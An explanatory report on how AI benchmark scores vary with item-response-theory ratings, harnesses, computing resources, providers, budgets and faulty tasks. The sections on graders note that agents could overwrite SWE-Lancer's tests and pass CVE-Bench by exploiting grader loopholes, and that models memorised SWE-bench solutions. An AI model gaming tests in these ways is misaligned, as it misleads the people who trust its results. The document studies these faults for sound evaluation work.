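CAISI combines its results with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, using only the record of who answered what correctly. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions. The resulting curve has a similar shape to METR's, but CAISI infers difficulty from the models' successes and failures instead of from how long the tasks take people.

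In the simplest version, the one-parameter model, the probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p*<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>))),

where θ<sub>i</sub> is the model's ability and δ<sub>j</sub> is the task's difficulty. A computer searches for the values that best fit the table of results.

If a hypothetical model A has an ability of 1 and model B has an ability of 0, A succeeds 88% of the time on an easy task (difficulty −1) and B 73%. On a hard task (difficulty 1), the figures are 50% and 27%. A's odds of success are 2.7 times B's on both tasks, although the gap in percentage points differs. If a third model has attempted only tasks as hard as the second one and solved 27% of them, the method gives it the same ability as B. CAISI can therefore place models on one scale even if they have not all taken the same tests.

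CAISI rates models' abilities on a scale similar to chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, the scale implies that Opus 4.6 has a 76% chance of solving it and GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance. To express the lag in months, CAISI plots the scores of the leading American and Chinese models against their release dates.

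### Objections to the eight months

DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, although its overall score is 199 points lower. Its leads were small, and most were on exams that both models had nearly mastered. Still, rating models with a single score means assuming that the better model has better odds on every task. A customer who needs mathematics would see no lag behind Opus 4.6, while one who needs an agent to rewrite software would see a large lag, so the overall estimate of eight months is a poor basis for either customer's plans.

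The overall score also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gives each of five subject areas equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only one of the nine benchmarks in its area, so it counted for about as much as the three mathematics exams together. Yet its abstract puzzles are further from paid work than software is.

The reproduced GPQA score is a good check on the weights and basic settings of DeepSeek's model, but a weak check on whether the agent set-up suited it. An unsuitable tool interface could have lowered its agent scores, as probably happened to o1 in Cuadron's first test. CAISI's SWE-bench budget is also much smaller than Epoch AI's, which allows two million tokens of new input and output plus 20 million of repeated input. If DeepSeek's model needs more tokens than its rivals, a small budget will make it look less capable than it is. CAISI used the same agent and budget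 for every model, which makes the comparison consistent, but the set-up may not suit them all equally well.

Two of the three tests with large gaps have weaknesses of their own. CAISI estimated the 32% on the hacking challenges from a subset of the tasks, using item response theory to fill in the rest. PortBench is secret, so DeepSeek cannot check its result. PortBench also seems to miss some progress, unless SWE-bench Verified overstates it. Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% on PortBench in July, about the same as Opus 4.6 in May, but it scored 87% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 79% for Opus 4.6.

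Other evaluators, using other tests, have estimated shorter lags. Mozilla's estimate is four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The exact number of months is therefore doubtful, and the US government, which runs CAISI, has an interest in the answer. It is more certain that there is a lag, because DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by a similar margin on ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, which ARC Prize and CAISI built separately.

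### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking

In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI compared the claims of the developer, Z.ai, with its own results. Z.ai had called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at similar token usage. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, if that includes hacking. But on PortBench, CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which is older than both Claude models Z.ai had named.

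GLM-5.2 was on average within a point of Opus 4.8 on the five science and mathematics exams, but trailed it by an average of 14 points on the four agentic benchmarks.

| Agentic benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 48.4 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 87.1 |

CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It rated the model's hacking ability higher, about level with Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Z.ai had published no cyber results, so its choice of tests had not made the model look better in this area. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on its narrow cyber tasks, which makes it less likely that CAISI's result was peculiar to its own tests.

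The same pattern appeared earlier with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model when it was released. It did better than Claude Opus 4, an older American model, on science and mathematics questions, but worse on all three agentic benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 83.8 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
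| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.3 | 66.7 | 91.9 |
| CVE-Bench (agentic hacking) | 50.5 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (agentic hacking) | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (agentic coding) | 56.2 | 66.7 | 63.0 |

A launch table with only the first three rows would have shown Kimi K2 Thinking well ahead of Opus 4. These results are also evidence that reasoning ability does not fully carry over to agentic tasks, though CAISI's choice of harness may explain part of the agentic gap.

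### Results for newer models

Independent checks on models from the second half of 2026 deal mostly with hacking. In July, UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The evaluators also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where the full 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

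The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own report from the same month gives 21.4%. Since independent evaluators can get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, a similar gap between a developer's score and theirs would not be evidence that the developer exaggerated.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It is the most recent Chinese model in NIST's list of public assessments. NIST houses CAISI, now called CAISSI (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). CAISI published its cyber assessment of the model on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

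Z.ai claimed on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting software flaws. Japan's AI Safety Institute supported this claim on 30 October, when it found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). Z.ai's claim of a 50% gain on its in-house Code Bench is much harder for outsiders to check.

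In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), Britain's AISI reported that Moonshot's October model did about as well as a Claude model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest. AISI had estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on such tasks, and in December it thought the gap had broadly held. These are good tests of acting over many steps, but they don't check the scores developers publish for software repair or office work.

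### Which kind of gap is commonest

Outsiders have rechecked too few of the scores developers report for anyone to count reliably how often independent results differ. Vaughan noted in *Benchmark Literacy* (2026) that one leaderboard listed SWE-bench Verified scores for 100 models in June 2026, and only Claude Fable 5's had been independently verified.

On agentic benchmarks, the most common gap is probably that developers and independent evaluators report different scores on the same test. This happens in all three SWE-bench pairs, and evaluators regularly find ordinary causes for such differences in their own set-ups. Cases like o3, where the developer's best score came from a version that customers could not use, produce larger gaps but seem to be rarer.

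The choice of tests does more to change how models compare. Changing the tests moved DeepSeek V4 Pro from two months behind the American frontier to eight, although CAISI reproduced the one DeepSeek score it reported checking. It is uncertain how common such gaps are among American developers, because CAISI's recent public assessments all examine Chinese models. Developers can also have good reasons for dropping a test. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* cites faults in the benchmark's tasks, which would be a reason to distrust both high and low scores.

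## How much of a score belongs to the harness

A developer and an outside evaluator can both measure correctly and still get very different scores for the same model, because they put different software, called a harness, around it. In an early example, OpenAI's o1 did far better on SWE-bench Verified after a change of interface. The largest well-documented effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, where a different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points.

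### The games and the human baseline

Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that at each step of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the agent receives only a set of legal actions and a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours.

In an invented game of this type, the agent presses "up" and a small block moves. It presses "up" again and nothing happens, so the grey cells may be a wall. Later it finds that a yellow cell changes the block's colour and that the level ends when a block of the right colour enters a frame. The next level keeps these rules and adds a moving guard.

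ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, chosen without regard to puzzle-solving skill. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. The official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the agent's action count on each level with that baseline and combines the results across games. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. Inefficient exploration lowers the score, but slow deliberation doesn't, because thinking doesn't count as an action.

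OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%, not 100%. Testers lost points when they gave up on a level or needed more actions than the median. Scores are capped at 100%, so quicker players could not fully offset these losses in the average.

The best verified score on the ARC-AGI-3 games was 0.51% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July. Two weeks later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for that model, which was tested only at high effort because the testing window was short.

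### What GPT-5.6 Sol could not remember

OpenAI was puzzled by the 7.8% score because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Its researchers read some of the logs and traced much of the low score to how the harness handled the model's memory.

After every action, the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning. The model could still see its earlier moves and the brief notes it had attached to them, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold at most 42 grids, and some games run to hundreds.

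The harness deleted the earlier thoughts from *h*<sub>t</sub>, the history in Liu and colleagues' formula, and later the oldest observations and actions too. Sol may have reasoned just as well, but with much less information. In the invented game, it might discover on its tenth move that yellow cells change the block's colour, and plan its next six moves accordingly. On the eleventh, it would see that it had stepped on a yellow cell, but unless it had written down why, it would have to rediscover the rule.

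OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The first, retained reasoning, sends the model's earlier thinking back to it with each request. The second, compaction, summarises a long history, whereas the standard harness cuts off the oldest part. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. The weights were the same, and Sol received no extra tools. Sol also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved more than the first.

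OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result and ran the test itself. It also gave no separate scores for the two settings, so their individual contributions are unknown. But ARC Prize tested the explanation's prediction on later models, and the results supported it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison was unsuitable because Sol had played the public games with OpenAI's settings, whereas Opus 5 had played the semi-private games with the standard harness. A score on one set of games is also a poor guide to a score on the other. ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects models to score lower on them, but with the standard harness Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The difference may be due to chance, since each score comes from a single run, or Sol may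 have seen material about the public games in training.

### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it on the semi-private games with two kinds of harness. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the features the model's developer built for managing context, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction.

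| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points with the standard harness and 0.6 with the adapter. Astra with its thinking switched off and its memory intact beat Astra at maximum effort without that memory by 34 points. On these games, extra effort seems to have helped mainly by making up for lost memory. A model that can look up its earlier conclusions needs much less thinking than one that has to reconstruct the rules on every turn.

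This may help explain why studies of reasoning effort disagree. More effort raises Astra's scores a lot with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, so a researcher who used only one of them could reach the opposite conclusion from a researcher who used only the other. However, the adapter scores are so close to 100% that more effort could not have raised them much, and harder games might still show a benefit.

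The drop from 35.2% with no thinking to 17.5% at low effort is odd. Each figure comes from one run, so the drop may be partly noise. With no private thinking, Astra may also have put more of its working into the visible notes, which the standard harness keeps.

Astra's better results with the adapter also cost less. On the combinations of game and effort level that it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster. All twelve runs still cost more than the $10,000 per run that ARC Prize's testing policy allows, so a model held to that cap would have had a smaller budget than Astra did.

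With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to stay ahead in action efficiency even after models learned to finish the games. The replays show that Astra took unusually good notes. It invented a shorthand for each game to record positions, rules and unfinished plans, for example "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". This skill matters a lot in the standard harness, where the model loses anything it does not write down.

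### Scores from different harnesses in one table

OpenAI's launch table listed Astra at 99.9%, Sol at 7.8% and Opus 5 at 30.2%. Astra's score came from OpenAI's own harness and the other two from the standard one. A footnote disclosed Astra's harness, but the table did not show that the other models had used a different one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the comparable scores, both from the standard harness, as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. It also notes that TNW's own launch coverage repeated the mismatched figures.

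How much of the rise from 7.8% to 99.9% belongs to the harness? For that one also needs Sol's score with OpenAI's settings on the semi-private games. A Hacker News commenter, intenex, quotes a note on OpenAI's chart that estimates it at about 30%. If so, there are two ways to divide the 92 points:

- Switch models first. Replacing Sol with Astra in the standard harness adds 55 points, and changing Astra's harness adds the other 37.
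- Switch harnesses first. Changing Sol's harness adds about 22 points, and replacing Sol with Astra adds about 70.

The harness accounts for 40% of the rise by one calculation and 24% by the other. Neither figure is more correct, because Astra gained more from the better harness than Sol did, and that extra gain comes from the combination of model and harness. By both calculations, the change of model accounts for most of the rise. Astra is a far better player than Sol, though the gap is smaller than the launch table suggests.

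OpenAI's table also shows each model's best score at any effort level. Astra's six adapter runs averaged 98.3%, and the 99.9% is the highest of them. TNW reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum effort. The difference is trivial here, but on a noisier benchmark, reporting the best of six runs could add several points.

ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, gives one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model without naming the harness, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5.6's 7.78% and GPT-6's 99.95% came from the same one. In November 2026 the list added 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) gives the standard-harness scores for these models and for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

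| Model | Standard harness | Higher listed score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable 5.2's 97.7% is presumably a Provider Adapter score, like the other three. Zvi Mowshowitz gave its standard score as 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), which may come from an earlier run or another effort level. Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with either figure, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapters. A buyer comparing the two models on unfamiliar games would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two columns, though the adapter scores are too close together to be strong evidence of the order.

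### Harnesses with code and files

Other developers have gone beyond retaining the model's reasoning and given it tools. In Schema, a harness built by Zeng and colleagues, the model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program's predictions against what happens, and uses the program to plan its moves. They reported about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

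Part of Schema's gain comes from second attempts. If a game scored below 80, the team reran it with the stronger model, or at higher effort for Sol, and kept the better result. An agent working in an unfamiliar setting would seldom be able to start over and keep only the better result.

A more general harness may be enough for a high score. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reported 99.95% for Opus 5 with an ordinary agent loop and basic tools for running commands and searching files. Its harness saves each new board to a file, so the model can search the whole game so far and write scripts to analyse it. Opus 5 also cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. With the standard harness, it scored 30.2%. Apart from any difference between the sets of games, the gain of nearly 70 points came from giving the same model a searchable memory and a way to run code.

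Even a much smaller model can do well this way. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next inside Codex, on a single graphics card and without internet access. The agent tested guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions. It recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files that persisted across context windows. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition, above GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the standard harness. The two systems took different tests, and Frieder's selected submissions included one with extra reinforcement learning, so the harness does not explain the whole difference. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices.

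ARC Prize tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict patrols, and compare its predictions with the actual board. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

### Is a shared harness fair?

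ARC Prize defends the standard harness mainly because giving every model the same interface lets readers attribute differences in scores to the models. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The standard harness also still separates the leading models, while their adapter scores now all fall between 97% and 100%.

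But an identical interface can affect models unequally. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that deletes that reasoning removes something they depend on, while a model that usually writes everything in visible notes loses little. The interfaces may also have differed. According to The Decoder, one point of dispute was whether ARC Prize had connected to Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If so, even the "standard" scores for Sol and Opus 5 are not quite comparable.

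The critics can also argue from the human baseline. ARC Prize says that it tries to give people and models the same test procedure. The people who played the games remembered what they had just been thinking, so a model that retains its reasoning is closer to their situation. A complete, searchable record of every board and the ability to write a route-finding program go well beyond what those players had. By this reasoning, the adapter best matches the human test, although compaction has no exact human equivalent.

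After OpenAI's July post, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said he accepts general-purpose settings that were "not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that every customer can use, but not harnesses made to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. OpenAI's adapter meets his criteria. Schema probably doesn't, because its creators designed it around these games. Strands Agents is borderline because its loop and tools are general, but it includes some code to turn the boards into text.

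Chollet's rule seems sensible. The shared harness suits comparisons between models, while the developer's settings show what its customers would get if they use those settings. A programmer who connects to Astra through an older interface and discards its reasoning may get results closer to the 62.7%.

The products also keep changing, so an agent's performance on long tasks could rise or fall without any change to the model. In Codex, OpenAI has introduced an experimental way for Astra to keep notes and search its earlier context, because repeated summaries can lose details such as why a repair failed. OpenAI said this would soon become the default.

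### Smaller effects on coding benchmarks

Most agentic benchmarks are less sensitive to the harness than ARC-AGI-3. In its analysis of why scores differ, Epoch AI reports that switching harnesses changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It found that the harness affects agentic scores more than any other part of the benchmark setup, especially for weaker models.

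Scores also depend on the interface the harness uses to call the model. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface, which it also used for ARC-AGI-3. The Chinese company MiniMax reported a gain of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, from using its own interface instead of the common OpenAI-style one.

Memory matters less in code repair, perhaps because a coding agent's edits and test files stay on disk, so an agent that has forgotten its reasoning can still read what it did. An agent's understanding of an ARC-AGI-3 game exists only in its thoughts and notes. If this explanation is right, harness effects should be large wherever an agent has to learn something that its surroundings do not record, such as a customer's preferences over a long conversation.

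When Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench set-up in February 2026, it changed the harness, the test environments and the token limits together, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the harness. Epoch gives no before-and-after figures for the upgrade, and by default it now shows only scores from the new version. Anyone who compares an old score with a new one could mistake the effect of the upgrade for progress in the models.

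The new harness is a compromise between a shared interface and a tailored one. Every model gets the same simple loop, a reminder of its remaining tokens after each turn, and a choice of two editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. Models from either company can therefore use a format they were probably trained on. Epoch AI separately reports results from Claude Code and Codex, the two companies' own coding agents.

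Developers also make such choices in their launch tables. On FrontierCode, a benchmark that tests whether code is fit to merge into a project, OpenAI gave Astra an instruction, resembling the one in Codex, to avoid unnecessary test files, follow the project's conventions and aim for clean code. OpenAI says it did not optimise the instruction for the benchmark, but the instruction fairly closely matches what such a benchmark rewards. The footnote about the instruction applies only to Astra, which scored 64.5% on the extended version, just below Claude Fable 5's 64.9%.

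### Memory, processors and time of day

Two evaluators can use the same model, harness and tasks and still get different scores because one has better computers. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for computing resources. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than under that setting.

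Extra resources helped in two ways. Up to about three times the recommended amount, they mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in the success rate was within the noise, because the agent would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Beyond that point, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. The agent was now solving problems in ways that had been impossible before, such as by installing large software packages or running memory-intensive tests.

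One task is to fit a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual data science tools, and if memory is tight, this uses it all up before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. Installing the tools works better when the memory limit is generous, so the choice of computer can change which model wins.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic varied the available memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and found that five times the memory added 1.54 points. It also noticed that success rates seemed to shift with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but did not measure this.

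Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 percentage points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. That threshold is reasonable for Terminal-Bench, and perhaps a little strict for SWE-bench if the set-ups differ only in memory. By this standard, the 0.4-point gap between Astra and Fable 5 on FrontierCode is too small to be meaningful. The 37-point gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores is far larger than any that computing resources are known to cause.

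### The same weights from different providers

When a company releases a model's weights, many other providers can host it and sell access under the same name, but the copies do not behave identically. Epoch AI ran several open models on the science exam GPQA Diamond through different providers, with four runs for each, and every model's score varied by provider.

The causes were mostly mundane. Some providers rejected requests because of traffic limits, returned empty answers, or cut answers off before the advertised length. In one case, Amazon's service did not receive the correct effort setting from the intermediary OpenRouter, so OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS performed the same at low, medium and high effort. A researcher who missed the error could easily have published the result as evidence that thinking longer doesn't help.

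Epoch AI's experiment counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers. In its normal evaluations, Epoch resolves these errors before reporting a score, so the differences between providers would look smaller, but not every evaluator resolves them. The problems affected newer models more than established ones. Z.ai's GLM-4.6, for example, fared noticeably worse than Alibaba's older Qwen3, which suggests that providers fix such bugs over time. Evaluators want to publish soon after a release, when the bugs are worst, so an early independent score below the developer's may reflect problems with the provider hosting the model.

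The effect could be larger for agents than in this exam, because an agent makes many requests per task. If a provider fails on 1% of requests and the harness doesn't retry them, a task with 50 requests has a 39% chance of at least one failure. If the harness retries each failed request once and the failures are independent, the chance falls to about 0.5%. When the provider is unreliable, whether the harness retries failed requests may affect an agent's score more than which of two good models it uses.

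### How scores grow with the budget

A larger token budget can raise a score even when everything else stays fixed. According to OpenAI's advice to outside testers, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% in cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute, and performance was still improving at the highest limit. The scores at both limits are therefore lower bounds on what the model can do.

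Reasoning effort is also part of the budget. OpenAI changed several scores after publishing its launch post for Astra. According to TNW, Sol's score on one set of recent software vulnerabilities went from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score is a better measure of what the model can do, but customers could not have obtained it because it came from a level of effort that OpenAI does not sell for Sol. The company said it was looking into restoring the lower score.

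Allowing more attempts is another way to use more compute, and it does not always change a comparison. On SRE-Bench, where the agent must work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. For Sol, the figures were 55.9% and 68.7%. Sol's small gain implies that there are many tasks it almost never solves, so more attempts of the same kind would not close the gap with Astra.

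A success rate reported without costs can make an agent look more or less useful than it is. OpenAI recommends that evaluators who make repeated attempts also consider the expected cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. Suppose one agent costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time, and another costs $150 and succeeds 60% of the time. The first costs $200 per success and the second $250. If a test can reliably recognise a correct result, the first agent is cheaper to use despite its much lower score. If a person has to check every attempt, reviewing the ten attempts that the first agent needs on average may cost more than running them.

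## Whether the tasks and graders measure the ability

Even when evaluators match the harness, the budget and the computers exactly, faulty tasks or a faulty grader can make the score misleading. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for a sound benchmark. An agent should be able to solve each task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should pass every correct solution and nothing else.

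WebVoyager, a benchmark for agents that use live websites, contains many invalid tasks. One is to find the current world record in the men's 100-metre sprint. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergence WebVoyager* that a model can probably answer this from memory, so a correct answer is no evidence that it can use the web.

One task in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, has an invalid grader. The task comes from flipt, an open-source project whose programmers once made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". They later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark uses their original tests. One test passes only if the code returns "false" when checking whether 3 "is not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4. According to the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an agent that implements the operator correctly therefore fails.

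### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues surveyed 17 agentic benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won awards at academic conferences. They compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers tasks, graders and the reporting of results, from faults that they and others had found. They then scored ten open benchmarks, giving one point for each item satisfied, and ran experiments to confirm the faults. Seven of the ten had invalid tasks, seven had invalid graders, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting.

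The customer-service benchmark tau-bench had the simplest fault. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the rules and refuse, but the grader checks only that the booking database has not changed. An agent that returned only empty responses passed all of these tasks, so it scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

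| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (websites) | The grader accepts some empty replies, and correct answers buried in irrelevant text | Scores 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the tests | 100% possible without solving a task |
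| OSWorld (computer use), Chrome tasks | Websites have changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

Zhu and colleagues put the largest relative errors at 100%. The do-nothing agent is an example, since all 38 of its points are undeserved. A good agent would gain much less from the same fault, because it would have refused most of the forbidden requests anyway. Faults like this therefore make weak agents look closer to strong ones than they are.

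The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications with known vulnerabilities. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader checked the database's log for the pause command, but the command can appear there without running, so agents could pass by writing it anywhere in a query. This fault alone inflated performance by 32.5%. In another attack, the agent had to trick the application into contacting a forbidden server, but the agent could contact the server directly. Closing that shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. Overall, the repairs reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points.

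### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench (2023) took its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code. The grader then runs two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the unrepaired code and should pass after a correct repair, and the other checks that the repair has not broken anything else.

Many of those tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each. It released the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that the best agents that month scored 20% on the original benchmark. By early 2026 the highest score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six percentage points in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark.

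OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the paper reports that 59.4% had serious flaws.

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct repair doesn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a repair that uses any other name fails.
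- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the task never mentions. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, no model could honestly score above 84%. But Anthropic soon reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, so the model must have passed more than 50 of the 82, even if all its failures were among them. A commenter in an April 2026 Hacker News thread noticed this discrepancy and wondered whether the audited problems were unrepresentative or Anthropic's score was suspect. Some of the flawed tasks may only be very hard, since a model can guess a function's name from the style of the surrounding code, or it may remember the name.

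OpenAI had found signs of memorization in its GPT-5.2 model, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the task doesn't mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then tested how much of the tasks three models had memorized. It gave GPT-5 each task with its reference solution and let it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. Another model judged how much task-specific detail they revealed, and OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had given the answer away. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or solutions. Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from one repair word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the substance of a task and its exact solution from the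 task's ID alone.

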